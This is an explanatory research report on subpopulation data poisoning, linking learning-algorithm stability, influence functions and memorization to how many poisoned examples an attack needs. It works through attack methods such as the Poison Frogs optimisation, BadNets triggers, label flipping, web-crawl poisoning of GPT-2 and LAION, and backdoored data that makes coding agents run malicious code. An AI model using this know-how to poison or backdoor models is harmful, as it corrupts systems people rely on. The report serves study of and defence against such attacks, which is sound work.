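# Local stability of learning algorithms and subpopulation data poisoning

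## Background: training data, poisoning attacks and subpopulations

Data poisoning is an attack in which someone adds or alters training examples to change how a machine learning model behaves. A subpopulation attack is data poisoning that targets one group of similar inputs, such as the records of one demographic group or a cluster of similar photographs. The attacker wants the model to make errors on the whole group, including members the attacker has never seen, and to behave normally on all other inputs. These attacks work because many learning algorithms are locally stable, which means that adding or removing one training example can change the model's predictions on similar inputs but barely changes its predictions on others. This local sensitivity also lets a model get rare cases right, since the training data may contain only a handful of relevant examples.

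### Learners, losses and decision boundaries

A *training set* $D = \{(x_i, y_i)\}_{i=1}^n$ is a list of examples. Each example pairs an input $x_i$ (an email, an X-ray, a row of census data) with a *label* $y_i$, the answer the model should give (spam or not spam, pneumonia or no finding). A *learner*, or learning algorithm, is a procedure $A$ that takes a training set $D$ and returns a model $A(D)$, which assigns a label to any input.

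A *loss* is a number that measures how badly a model does on an example. The simplest is the 0–1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, so its average is the error rate. Neural network classifiers output a probability for each label and usually train on the cross-entropy loss, $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives to the example's label. Most learners look for parameters that make the average loss on the training set small. This procedure doesn't check whether the labels are correct, so a wrong label affects the parameters in the same way as a right one.

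The *decision boundary* is the surface in input space where the model's prediction switches from one label to another. A poisoner tries to move this surface until the chosen inputs lie on the wrong side.

How easily part of the boundary can move depends on the model. A *k-nearest-neighbours* classifier stores the training set, finds the $k$ stored examples closest to a new input, and returns the most common label among them. A *linear classifier* computes a weighted sum of the input's features, $w \cdot x + b$, and picks one label if the sum is positive and the other if it is negative, so its boundary is a single flat surface. A *neural network* passes the input through a series of layers, each of which multiplies by a matrix of weights and applies a simple nonlinear function. The last layer is in effect a linear classifier applied to the output of the earlier layers, which is called the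 network's *learned representation* of the input. Two photographs of the same kind of car can differ in almost every pixel and still lie close together in the representation, so "similar" inputs often means inputs whose representations are close. Developers often use *transfer learning*, which means starting from a network already trained on a large dataset and then either retraining only the last layer or adjusting all the layers.

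### What a poisoner can change

The simplest way to poison a training set is to add examples to it, so that the learner trains on $D \cup D_p$, where $D_p$ is the attacker's set of poisoned examples. The attacker needs access only to the sources from which the developer collects data, not to the dataset. *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (Jagielski, Severi and colleagues, 2020), which introduced the subpopulation attack, gives the example of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI trained on web pages that at least three Reddit users had interacted with. An attacker could have inserted a page using a few Reddit accounts. *SAGE* (2026) cites a similar vulnerability in large image datasets such as LAION-400M, where an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of the data by buying expired web domains that the dataset still listed.

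Altering existing examples takes more access. In a set of 26,684 chest X-rays, Kulkarni, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, flipped from 5% to 100% of the pneumonia labels to "no finding" in one demographic group at a time. The resulting networks missed more pneumonia in the targeted group, while their overall performance held steady. In a clean-label attack, the attacker alters the inputs and leaves the labels alone. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues, 2026) describes both kinds of attack in one scheme, where the attacker may alter at most $n$ examples, moving each input by at most $\epsilon$ and each label by at most $\nu$. Setting $\epsilon = 0$ leaves only label flipping, and setting $\nu = 0$ leaves only clean-label attacks. A stronger attacker may replace the $n$ examples with arbitrary ones.

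Jagielski and colleagues use the confusing term "label flipping" to mean that the attacker takes examples from a separate collection, gives them a wrong label and adds them to the training data. The clean examples keep their correct labels, and the two sets pull the model in opposite directions.

### Four goals

An attack on *overall accuracy* aims to make the model useless for everyone. In 2008 Nelson, Barreno and colleagues showed that an attacker who controlled 1% of the training messages could do this to SpamBayes, a spam filter. The attacker sends spam full of words that are common in legitimate mail, so the filter learns to treat those words as evidence of spam and starts to block ordinary email. Smaller attacks have sometimes worked in experiments. In *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (2012), a single added point, the best of five attempts, raised a classifier's error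 on handwritten digits from 2–5% to 15–20%. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014) reports that without such selection the same damage took at least 4–6% of the training data. People outside research also pursue this goal. In January 2026 Futurism reported on Poison Fountain, a campaign to degrade AI companies' models by feeding bad data to their web crawlers.

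An attacker may instead want the wrong answer on *one chosen input*. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, did this with a single, correctly labelled image. Suppose the target $t$ is a photograph of a fish, and the attacker wants the model to call it a dog. The attacker starts from a photograph $b$ of a dog and searches for a poison image

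$$p = \arg\min_x \; \|f(x) - f(t)\|^2 + \beta \|x - b\|^2,$$

where $f$ maps an image to the network's learned representation and $\beta$ sets the balance between the two terms. The second term keeps $p$ looking like the dog, so an honest labeller will call it a dog. The first term places $p$ almost on top of the fish in the representation. Retraining the last layer then moves the boundary to put $p$ on the dog side, and the nearby fish goes with it. Shafahi and colleagues repeated this for 1,099 different targets and succeeded every time, while accuracy on the test images fell by 0.2 percentage points on average. The setting was a kind one for the attacker. The last layer had 2,048 weights and only 1,801 training examples, so it could fit every example exactly, poison included. When the team let all the layers train, they needed about 50 poison images per target and succeeded at most 60%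 of the time.

A *backdoor* attack targets any input that carries a *trigger*, a pattern the attacker chooses. In *BadNets* (2017), Gu and colleagues trained a traffic-sign detector on images in which some stop signs carried a small mark and were labeled as speed-limit signs. The detector then misread more than 90% of marked stop signs as speed-limit signs. When the team stuck a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign near their office, the detector called it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. This attack requires tampering with both the training data and the input. The experiments also poisoned a large share of the training set, starting at 10%, as Severi and Oprea note in their lecture notes *Poisoning attacks* (2021). The idea has since spread to AI coding agents, and *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) describes poisoned datasets and model files that make them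 run malicious code.

The fourth goal is to target a *subpopulation*. The interactive article *Poisoning Attacks and Subpopulation Susceptibility* suggests two motives: a malware author may want a detector to pass one family of malicious programs, and someone may want a hiring model to favour or reject one demographic group. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, NIST (2025), records a real incident similar to the first example at VirusTotal, a service that collects and classifies suspicious files. Attackers submitted many similar but not identical samples of one ransomware family so that the service would misclassify that family. Later work also applies this goal to recommender systems, which *Spattack* (2025) poisons to reach particular groups of users.

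### The formal definition

Jagielski and colleagues define a subpopulation as a part of the input space whose points are close to one another under some distance function. The choice of distance function largely determines what counts as a subpopulation. If the distance is 0 between members of the same demographic group and 1 between members of different groups, the subpopulations are the demographic groups studied in fairness research. Euclidean distance in a network's learned representation instead gives clusters of images that look alike.

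The attacker picks out the subpopulation with a *filter function* $\mathcal{F}$, which returns 1 for inputs in the group and 0 for all others. A subpopulation attack consists of a filter function and a poisoned set $D_p$. Write $M = A(D)$ for the model trained without the poison and $M_p = A(D \cup D_p)$ for the model trained with it. Two quantities measure the attack's effect on fresh examples $(x, y)$ from the data distribution:

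$$\text{Target}(\mathcal{F}, D_p) = \Pr[M_p(x) \neq y \mid \mathcal{F}(x) = 1] - \Pr[M(x) \neq y \mid \mathcal{F}(x) = 1]$$

$$\text{Collat}(\mathcal{F}, D_p) = \Pr[M_p(x) \neq y \mid \mathcal{F}(x) = 0] - \Pr[M(x) \neq y \mid \mathcal{F}(x) = 0]$$

*Target damage* is the error rate on the subpopulation for the model trained with the poison, minus the error rate there for the model trained without it. *Collateral damage* is the same difference measured outside the subpopulation. The attacker wants target damage to be large and collateral damage to be near zero.

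In one of the paper's experiments, a network predicted from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Poisoning lowered its accuracy on Black women who were high-school graduates from 91.4% to 76.7%, a target damage of 0.147. Any wrong label counts toward target damage, but some attackers want a specific wrong label. *(A)iSpy* (2026) gives the example of making a classifier label green cars as birds while it classifies everything else correctly.

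The *poisoning rate* $\alpha$ is the number of poisoned examples divided by the number $m$ of clean training examples from the attacked subpopulation, so the attacker adds $\alpha m$ examples. In the census experiment $\alpha$ was 2, or two poisoned examples for every clean one in the subpopulation. A high rate can still be a small share of the full training set. If a subpopulation supplies 250 of 25,000 training examples, a rate of 1 means 250 added examples, about 1% of the whole. Other authors divide by the size of the full training set, which gives a far smaller rate for the same attack.

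### Between one input and all inputs

The filter function shows how three of the four goals relate. If $\mathcal{F}$ returns 1 for a single input, the attack is the one that Shafahi and colleagues carried out. If it returns 1 for every input, there are no inputs outside the group to protect, and the attack is on overall accuracy. Subpopulation attacks fall between these extremes. Backdoors fit this scheme less well. *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (2026) treats inputs with a trigger as a subpopulation that the attacker constructs, but such inputs, unlike members of an ordinary subpopulation, almost never occur in natural data.

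The middle of the range has practical attractions for an attacker. If a fraction $q$ of all inputs belongs to the group, the model's overall error rises by

$$q \cdot \text{Target} + (1 - q) \cdot \text{Collat}.$$

With $q = 0.01$, a target damage of 0.5 and no collateral damage, half of the group's predictions go from right to wrong and overall error rises by half a percentage point. NIST describes monitoring overall accuracy as the usual way to notice an attack on the whole model, but a developer who watches only that could easily miss this attack. An attack on one input is even harder to notice, but the attacker must know that exact input in advance and gains nothing from any other.

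Both NIST and the survey by Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning*, nevertheless classify subpopulation attacks as targeted attacks, alongside those on single inputs. This grouping makes sense if stealth is what matters, but a subpopulation attack, unlike one on a single input, must *generalise*. The poison has to change predictions on members of the group that the attacker did not have. Jagielski and colleagues therefore measure damage only on test examples that were not used to build the attack.

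Limiting collateral damage is a separate difficulty that depends on how well the model distinguishes the targeted group from similar data. In the chest X-ray experiments, flipping the labels of patients aged 60 to 80 also harmed predictions for those aged 40 to 60, presumably because the network could not easily distinguish the two groups' images.

### What the attacker knows

A *threat model* is a set of assumptions about what an attacker can see and do. In the one Jagielski and colleagues adopt, the attacker can add a small number of examples to the training set but cannot change or delete existing ones. The attacker never sees the training set or the model's parameters, and cannot alter the inputs to the finished model. The attacker does have an *auxiliary dataset* from the same distribution as the training data, enough computing power to train a comparable model, and knowledge of the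 loss. In most of the experiments, the attacker also knows the network's architecture. In one experiment where the attacker did not know the architecture, the attack still worked but did less damage.

Security researchers call this a gray-box setting, between full knowledge of the system and almost none. It assumes a less powerful attacker than the other attacks on neural networks described above. Gu and colleagues assumed control over the training process, and Shafahi and colleagues assumed knowledge of the parameters of the network that the victim starts from. The assumption about the auxiliary dataset is generous, however. In the experiments on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images, the team split 50,000 training images evenly between victim and attacker, so the attacker had as much data as the victim, and of the same kind. Public datasets make a similar situation plausible for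 common tasks. An attacker with a smaller or less representative sample would presumably do worse.

Even with these advantages, the outcome depends on the learner. A k-nearest-neighbours prediction depends only on $k$ labels, so an attacker who supplies most of them determines the prediction. A linear classifier has one boundary for all inputs, so clean data from other groups may limit how far an attacker can move it for one group. Neural networks fall somewhere between these two. In the census experiment, the poisoned examples outnumbered the group's clean ones two to one, so a majority vote over the group's training labels would have given every member the attacker's label. The network still classified 76.7% of the members correctly, so its predictions depended on more than those labels. The number of examples an attacker must supply to change a prediction therefore depends on how much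 that prediction relies on nearby training data.

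## Measuring how one training example changes a prediction

The most direct way to find out how much a prediction depends on one training example is to delete that example, train again and compare the two models. Write $D^{\setminus i}$ for the training set $D$ without its $i$-th example, and $\ell(M, z)$ for the loss of a model $M$ on an example $z = (x, y)$. The *leave-one-out effect* of example $i$ at $z$ is

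$$\ell(A(D^{\setminus i}), z) - \ell(A(D), z).$$

A positive value means the example helped the model at $z$. A training set of 50,000 images has 50,000 such values for every test image, and each one requires a full training run. Theorists therefore look for bounds on the effect, and experimenters for estimates that need less computation.

### Uniform stability

The first bounds had nothing to do with attackers. Statisticians wanted to know how well a model's error on its training data predicts its error on new data. The *generalization gap* is the expected loss on a fresh example minus the average loss on the training set. Bousquet and Elisseeff (2002), in *Stability and Generalization*, bounded this gap for learners on which no single example has much effect. A learner has *uniform stability* $\beta$ if

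$$|\ell(A(D), z) - \ell(A(D^{\setminus i}), z)| \le \beta$$

for every training set $D$, every removed example $i$ and every point $z$.

The proof that a small $\beta$ implies a small gap has two steps. The first bounds the average gap. A training example $z_i$ and a fresh example $z'$ come from the same distribution, so the loss on $z_i$ can be lower on average only because the learner trained on it. The expected gap therefore equals the expected drop in the loss at $z'$ when $z'$ replaces $z_i$ in the training set. This replacement is one removal and one addition, so the drop is at most $2\beta$.

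The second step shows that the gap on any particular training set is probably close to its average. Let $M$ be the largest possible loss and $n$ the number of training examples. Swapping one example changes the expected loss by at most $2\beta$ and the average training loss by at most $2\beta + M/n$, so the gap changes by at most $4\beta + M/n$. McDiarmid's inequality, a standard result in probability, states that a quantity is nearly constant if it depends on many independent variables and no single one can move it much. With probability at least $1 - \delta$, it follows that

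$$\text{gap} \le 2\beta + (4n\beta + M)\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

This bound is useful only if $\beta$ shrinks about as fast as $1/n$. With $n = 50{,}000$, $M = 1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the gap is at most about 0.027 if $\beta = 1/n$. If $\beta = 0.01$, the bound is about 11, which is uninformative because the loss never exceeds 1.

Some learners meet this standard. Bousquet and Elisseeff proved that $\beta$ falls as $1/(\lambda n)$ for a family that includes versions of the support vector machine, where $\lambda$ is the strength of a penalty on complicated models. Other learners fail it badly. Under the 0–1 loss, removing an example changes the loss at a point by either 0 or 1, so $\beta$ is 1 for every learner except those that ignore their data, for which it is 0.

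The $k$-nearest-neighbours classifier shows how misleading the worst case can be. A randomly chosen training example is one of the $k$ neighbours of a given point with probability $k/n$, so removing it changes the prediction there with at most that probability. But where the vote is close, removing one neighbour can flip the prediction, so $\beta$ is 1. Bousquet and Elisseeff also studied *hypothesis stability*, which averages the change over training sets and test points. Nearest-neighbour classifiers satisfy it, but it gives a weaker guarantee because the bound grows with $1/\sqrt{\delta}$ instead of $\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)}$. For a guarantee that holds 99.9% of the time ($\delta = 0.001$), those factors are about 32 and 2.6.

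### Locally elastic stability

Deng, He and Su (2021), in *Toward Better Generalization Bounds with Locally Elastic Stability*, replaced the single constant with a function of two examples. A learner has *locally elastic stability* $\beta_n(\cdot, \cdot)$ if

$$|\ell(A(D), z) - \ell(A(D^{\setminus i}), z)| \le \beta_n(z_i, z)$$

for every training set of size $n$, every $i$ and every $z$. The bound can be large when $z_i$ and $z$ are two photographs of planes and tiny when one is a plane and the other a cat. The largest value of $\beta_n$ over all pairs is a uniform stability constant.

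Their theorem assumes that $\beta_n(z', z) = \beta(z', z)/n$ for some bounded function $\beta$ that does not depend on $n$ and varies smoothly with the removed example. Define

$$\bar\beta = \sup_{z'} \mathbb{E}_z\, \beta(z', z).$$

To find $\bar\beta$, average the effect of one training example over all test points, and then take the training example for which this average is largest. For large enough $n$, with probability at least $1 - \delta$,

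$$\text{gap} \le \frac{2\bar\beta}{n} + 2\,(2\bar\beta + \eta + M)\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $\eta$ is any positive constant (a smaller $\eta$ requires a larger $n$). A training example may have an enormous effect on a few test points without raising $\bar\beta$ much. The guarantee keeps the mild dependence on $\delta$ that uniform stability gives, but it isn't yet a usable number for a neural network. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that $M$ is typically very large for such models, and that the theorem needs a large $n$.

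The bounds they derive for particular learners are also less local than the name suggests, because the formulas contain no measure of how similar the two inputs are. For kernel methods with a penalty of strength $\lambda$, they prove that $\beta_n(z_i, z)$ is at most a constant times $\kappa(x_i)\,\kappa(x)/(\lambda n)$, where $\kappa(x)$ measures the size of the input $x$. For stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which trains a model in many small steps on a few examples at a time, the bound is also a product of two factors, one for each example. The evidence that an example has less effect on predictions for dissimilar inputs therefore comes from experiments.

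Deng and colleagues ran such an experiment on CIFAR-10, a dataset of images in ten classes. Using ResNet-18, a pre-trained 18-layer image network, they estimated how removing each training image would change the loss on each test image if only the last layer were retrained. The largest change for any pair of training and test images was 3.05. The largest change for any one training image, averaged over the test images, was 0.02, smaller by a factor of 153. They repeated this with a *random feature model*, in which the layers below the last keep random weights, and the corresponding values were 1.73 and 0.04, a ratio of 43.

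These ratios alone do not prove locality, because a few badly fitted test images could produce the largest values. The breakdown by class is better evidence. Removing a plane changed the loss on other planes about seven times as much as the loss on cats, and both models showed larger effects within classes than between them. A linear model did not show this pattern. But seven is much smaller than 153, so "same class" is at best a rough description of which images a training example affects.

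### The effect of a single training step

The idea behind these measurements came from an earlier paper. He and Su (2019), in *The Local Elasticity of Neural Networks*, asked what happens to the prediction at $x'$ when SGD takes one step on the example $(x, y)$. Let $f(x, w)$ be the model's output with weights $w$, and let $c(u)$ be the size of the change that the step causes in the output at an input $u$. They measured

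$$S(x, x') = \frac{c(x')}{c(x)},$$

the change at $x'$ relative to the change at $x$ itself. A model is *locally elastic* if this ratio is large for similar inputs and falls off gradually as $x'$ moves away from $x$.

They first trained networks to separate two artificial classes of points, each lying along a curved shape, and compared $S$ for pairs of points with the distance between them along the shape. In one data set, the correlation was −0.97 for a neural network and −0.48 for a linear network of the same size. In another, the correlations were −0.92 and −0.14, respectively.

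The difference comes from the nonlinear function in each layer. For a small step, the change at $x'$ is proportional to the inner product of two gradients, $\nabla_w f(x, w) \cdot \nabla_w f(x', w)$. In a linear model this makes the ratio

$$\frac{x \cdot x' + 1}{\|x\|^2 + 1},$$

which can grow without limit as $x'$ moves away. With one-dimensional inputs $x = 1$ and $x' = 10$ it is 11/2, so a step on $x$ moves the distant prediction 5.5 times as much as the prediction at $x$. In a two-layer network with random weights and a common nonlinearity, the ReLU, each neuron is active for some inputs and outputs zero for the rest. He and Su show that the same expression then appears multiplied by the fraction of neurons active at $x$ that are also active at $x'$. Inputs that activate different neurons share few weights that matter to both, so a step on one barely moves the other.

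Real images gave more mixed results. He and Su trained networks to tell a mixed group, such as 5s and 8s, from other digits, giving the whole group one label. They recorded how each training step on one member changed the predictions for the others, then grouped the images that affected one another most. This separated 5s from 8s with 75.9% accuracy, compared with 50.4% for ordinary clustering of the pixels, which is no better than chance. A convolutional network separated 5s from 9s with 97.6% accuracy. On six pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, the best scores were only between 53.5% and 63%. Deng and colleagues add that freshly initialised networks lack the pattern and show it clearly only after several passes through the training data. He and Su offered no general proof, but they suggested that local elasticity might support a notion of stability that depends on the distance between inputs.

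### Influence functions

A single training step isn't a full retraining, and Deng and colleagues needed to know the result of retraining without doing it thousands of times. They used an *influence function*, a tool from robust statistics that Koh and Liang brought to deep learning in 2017. Suppose the parameters $\hat\theta$ minimise the average training loss, so that its gradient there is zero. Now raise the weight of example $z_i$ by a small amount $\epsilon$. The extra term $\epsilon \nabla \ell(\hat\theta, z_i)$ unbalances the gradient, and the parameters must move until it is zero again. If $H$ is the *Hessian*, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, the move is approximately $-\epsilon H^{-1} \nabla \ell(\hat\theta, z_i)$. Removing the example means setting $\epsilon = -1/n$, so the loss at $z$ changes by about

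$$\frac{1}{n}\, \nabla \ell(\hat\theta, z)^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla \ell(\hat\theta, z_i).$$

The gradient on the right gives the direction in which the removed example had been pushing the parameters. Multiplying by the inverse Hessian converts this into a change in the parameters, which is large in directions where the training loss is nearly flat. The gradient on the left converts that change into a change in the loss at $z$.

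In *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) split the formula another way, into a product of three terms: how strongly the training example's loss responds to the model's output there, how similar the two inputs are in terms of the model's gradients, and how strongly the behaviour of interest responds to the model's output at the test point. The first term is close to zero for an example that the model already fits confidently and large for a mislabelled one. An attacker controls the first two terms, and both are large for a mislabelled example placed near the target.

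The approximation works well when the loss is convex, meaning it has a single basin, as in logistic regression. Deep networks break its assumptions. The formula requires a true minimum where the loss curves upwards in every direction, but *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers rarely train networks to convergence and that the loss often has flat or downward-curving directions. The usual repairs make $H$ invertible but also shift the result away from the leave-one-out effect. *SoK* (Usynin, Knolle and Kaissis, 2023), a survey of memorization in machine learning, reports that influence functions correlate poorly with true leave-one-out effects, apparently even more poorly in larger and deeper networks. It recommends methods based on retraining to anyone with the computing power.

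Different ways of measuring an example's effect can also disagree. Li and colleagues tested this with logistic regression on small pictures of clothing, where they could compute everything exactly. Ranking the training examples by the effect of a single gradient step gave an order almost uncorrelated with the ranking from the inverse-Hessian formula. Both rankings are correct, but they measure different effects. He and Su measured single-step effects, while Deng and colleagues mostly used the inverse-Hessian kind of measurement, so their results support each other on the existence of a local pattern but not on which particular examples matter.

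### Better attribution

*Training-data attribution* methods trace a model's behaviour back to its training examples. In 2022, Ilyas and colleagues introduced *datamodels*, one such method that avoids the Hessian. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes it, the method trains many models on random subsets of the data, then fits a linear regression to predict the output on one test example based on which training examples were included. Each coefficient estimates one training example's influence on that output. A successor, TRAK, needs only a few training runs because it treats the trained network as a linear model and compresses its gradients.

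*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) drops the assumption that training ends at a minimum and instead differentiates through the training run. The method starts from the loss on one test example and works backwards through every update, adding up how much the weight of each training example contributed. To test it, Ilyas and Engstrom removed random 1% subsets of CIFAR-10, retrained a small ResNet, and compared the actual losses with the predicted ones. The correlation was 0.96, versus about 0.25 for earlier methods. For a two-billion-parameter language model fine-tuned on instructions, the correlation was 0.97, while earlier methods did no better than chance.

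This accuracy applies only to one specific model, because the method fixes all the randomness in training. It doesn't predict how a newly trained model would turn out. An attacker who doesn't know the victim's random seed needs to average over many seeds, which Ilyas and Engstrom note is possible, but this multiplies the computation. Training must also respond smoothly to small changes in the weights of the examples, and some standard training procedures must be modified to do so. Each test example requires its own backward pass, which takes three to five times as much computation as training. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) reduces this computation by running the backward pass on well-chosen combinations of test examples and reconstructing the individual results.

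These methods predict the effect of removing a set of examples by adding up their individual influences. The sum is a linear approximation that gets worse as the set grows. Ilyas and Engstrom's predictions were nearly perfect when they removed 1% of the data and noticeably worse at 20%. Li and colleagues found that the inverse-Hessian formula also got worse as they made larger changes to an example's weight. A poisoner adds many similar, wrongly labelled examples instead of removing random ones, so the error could be larger in an attack than in these tests.

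Both attackers and defenders use attribution. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025) used gradients through the training run to construct poison that lowers a model's overall accuracy. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) describes an attack called Infusion that uses influence functions to choose and alter training examples, and notes that it worked reliably only on image models. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) recovered the poisoned examples behind backdoors in controlled tests. Attribution also gives evidence of locality. *STRIDE* (2026) found, across several data sets, that most of the influence on the prediction at a test point comes from a small fraction of the training examples.

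### Memorization and cross-influence

Retraining remains the most trustworthy measure, and Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, found a way to do it for every example at once. They measured two quantities. The *memorization score* of a training example is the probability that the model predicts its label when the example is in the training set, minus the same probability when it is not:

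$$\text{mem}(i) = \Pr_{M \leftarrow A(D)}[M(x_i) = y_i] - \Pr_{M \leftarrow A(D^{\setminus i})}[M(x_i) = y_i].$$

The probabilities are over the randomness in training. A score near 0 means the rest of the data already determines the label, while a score near 1 means the model gets the example right only because it trained on it. Replacing $(x_i, y_i)$ inside the brackets with a test example $(x'_j, y'_j)$ gives the influence of training example $i$ on test example $j$, which Usynin and colleagues call *cross-influence*.

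Estimating these scores by deleting one example at a time would take millions of training runs for a set of 50,000 examples. Feldman and Zhang instead trained a few thousand models, each on a random 70% of the data. Each example is in the training data of about 70% of the models, so comparing those models with the rest gives its score, and the same models can be used for every example. Feldman and Zhang used 2,000 models for ImageNet, which has more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes, and 4,000 for CIFAR-100, which has small images in 100 classes.

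About 32% of the ImageNet training examples had memorization scores of 0.3 or more. Some were mislabelled or ambiguous, and others were unusual but correctly labelled. Removing them lowered test accuracy by 3.4 percentage points, while removing the same number of random examples lowered it by 2.6, so memorized examples contributed more to accuracy than the average example. The theory of rare subpopulations explains why.

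Feldman and Zhang then looked for pairs in which a memorized training example raised the probability of a correct answer on a test example of the same class by at least 0.15. ImageNet had 1,641 such pairs, involving 1,462 test examples, or 2.9% of the test set, and 1,298 of them depended this strongly on just one training example. The two images in a pair usually look alike. Pairs with an influence above 0.4 were nearly always near-duplicates or photographs from the same series, but more than 80% of pairs were below that level.

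The clearest evidence of locality comes from Feldman and Zhang's experiment in which they deleted the influential training examples from CIFAR-100 and trained again. Overall accuracy fell from 76.1% to 73.5%. On the 888 test examples in the pairs, it fell from 72.1% to 45.4%, which accounts for about 94% of the overall drop. Accuracy on the other 91% of the test set was almost unchanged. Feldman and Zhang had used the same test set to pick those 888 examples, which makes a large effect more likely, but a drop of 27 points is too big for that alone to explain.

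To save time in their final experiment, Feldman and Zhang trained a network once on all of CIFAR-100, froze all but the last layer, and repeated the measurement by retraining only that layer. The number of examples with memorization scores above 0.25 dropped from 18,099 to 38. Most of the memorization had happened in the learned representation, which the "removed" examples still influenced. Deng and colleagues also kept the lower layers fixed, so their CIFAR-10 figures describe transfer learning with a frozen network and may well understate how much a single example matters when all the layers train.

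### From stability to a minimum number of poisons

Stability theory deals with removing one example, but adding an example is the same operation in reverse. The following derivation is this report's own and starts from Deng and colleagues' definition.

Suppose an attacker adds examples $q_1, \dots, q_p$ to a clean training set $D$ of size $n$. Let $D_0 = D$, and let $D_j$ be the set after the first $j$ additions. Removing $q_j$ from $D_j$ gives back $D_{j-1}$, so locally elastic stability bounds the change in loss that $q_j$ causes at $z$ by $\beta_{n+j}(q_j, z)$. Adding up the $p$ steps gives

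$$|\ell(A(D_p), z) - \ell(A(D), z)| \le \sum_{j=1}^{p} \beta_{n+j}(q_j, z) = \sum_{j=1}^{p} \frac{\beta(q_j, z)}{n+j} \le \frac{p\,\beta^*(z)}{n},$$

where $\beta^*(z) = \sup_{q} \beta(q, z)$ is the effect at $z$ of the most damaging example the attacker could add. To change the loss at $z$ by $\Delta$, the attacker therefore needs

$$p \ge \frac{n\,\Delta}{\beta^*(z)}.$$

Suppose a classifier with two labels gives the correct one a probability of 0.9. To flip the prediction, the attacker must push that probability below 0.5, which raises the cross-entropy loss from 0.105 to 0.693, so $\Delta = 0.588$. With $n = 50{,}000$, a point where $\beta^*(z) = 50$ needs at least 588 poisoned examples, while a point where $\beta^*(z) = 5{,}000$ might need only 6. These values of $\beta^*$ are invented for illustration. Measured sensitivities can't simply replace them, because experimenters measure sensitivity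 on clean data and the derivation requires a bound that holds for every training set along the way, including the poisoned ones. The result also only rules out attacks with fewer examples, and doesn't show that an attack of that size exists.

The generalization theorem depends on $\bar\beta$, which averages each training example's effect over test points, while the attacker's minimum depends on $\beta^*(z)$ at one chosen point. If every training example had an effect of size $B$ on a fraction $q$ of all inputs and no effect on the rest, then $\bar\beta$ would be $qB$ and $\beta^*(z)$ would be $B$. With a small $q$, the learner would generalize well, but the attacker's minimum at any given point would still depend on the full effect $B$. Under this all-or-nothing assumption, the ratio of 153 for ResNet-18 would mean that each training image affects about 0.65% of inputs.

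Generalization theory and poisoning make different assumptions about the test point, so there is no contradiction here. The theory assumes that the test point is independent of the training data. *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (2025) observes that an attacker who chooses the poison with a particular test point in mind destroys this independence. Earlier theoretical work included the attacker in its definitions. *Learning and Certification under Instance-targeted Poisoning* (2021) defines the robustness of a prediction as the smallest number of changes to the training set that makes it vulnerable, for which $n\Delta/\beta^*(z)$ is a lower bound. *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* (2022) describes resistance to such attacks as a stronger form of stability, in which an adversary changes many examples at once and chooses them after seeing the test point. A small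 uniform stability constant would help against these attacks, and training with differential privacy limits the effect of each example in a related way.

### A worked example with nearest neighbours

A k-nearest-neighbours classifier is simple enough to illustrate this with exact numbers (again the author's own calculation). Let $k = 5$, with two possible labels and $n = 10{,}000$ training examples. Twenty of these examples, all correctly labelled, come from one subpopulation that forms a tight cluster far from everything else.

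This learner is very stable on average. Deleting a random training example changes the prediction at a given point with probability at most 5/10,000. Bousquet and Elisseeff's bound for hypothesis stability then implies that, with 95% probability, the true error rate exceeds the leave-one-out estimate by at most 0.15. With a million training examples, this bound falls to 0.015.

Now suppose an attacker targets one input $x$ in the cluster. All five of its neighbours vote for the correct label, so the wrong label's share of the vote is 0. Each added example can displace at most one neighbour, which raises that share by at most 1/5. The attacker therefore needs at least three examples to pass one half, and three are enough if they lie closer to $x$ than its third-nearest clean neighbour does. This number doesn't depend on the size of the training set, so the attack still takes three examples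 when there are a million training examples and the generalization guarantee is ten times as tight.

The definition of locally elastic stability is awkward here because its bound must hold for every possible training set, including sets in which the nearest neighbours of $x$ are very far away. Almost any example is among the five nearest neighbours in some such set, so the formal bound on the change in vote share is 1/5 for practically every pair and isn't local. It also doesn't shrink as $1/n$, although the theorem assumes it does. If an attacker can only add examples, every training set they can produce contains the clean data. Restricted to those sets, the bound is local, because a poisoned example farther from $x$ than $x$'s fifth-nearest clean neighbour has no effect on the prediction at $x$.

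Finally, suppose the attacker wants to cause wrong predictions across the whole subpopulation and doesn't know which of its members will appear later. The attacker adds $p$ wrongly labelled examples to the cluster, distributed like the 20 clean ones. The five nearest neighbours of a new member are then a random draw from $20 + p$ examples, and the prediction is wrong if at least three of the five are poisoned.

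| Poisoned examples | Poisoning rate | Target damage |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.19 |
| 20 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 40 | 2 | 0.80 |

Collateral damage is zero, because no input outside the cluster has a neighbour inside it. Attacking the group takes more examples than attacking one input, because the attacker can't place each example next to a known target, but 40 examples are only 0.4% of the original training set. At the same poisoning rate of 2, the target damage to the neural network in the census experiment was 0.147.

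## Conditions that tie a prediction to its subpopulation

In the nearest-neighbour example, poisoned labels changed predictions across a whole cluster because the learner predicts by a vote among nearby points. Neural networks and linear classifiers have no such rule built in, so theorists have looked for conditions under which they behave similarly. The earliest such condition came from work on why the most accurate models fit nearly every label in their training sets, including the wrong ones.

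### Data with a long tail

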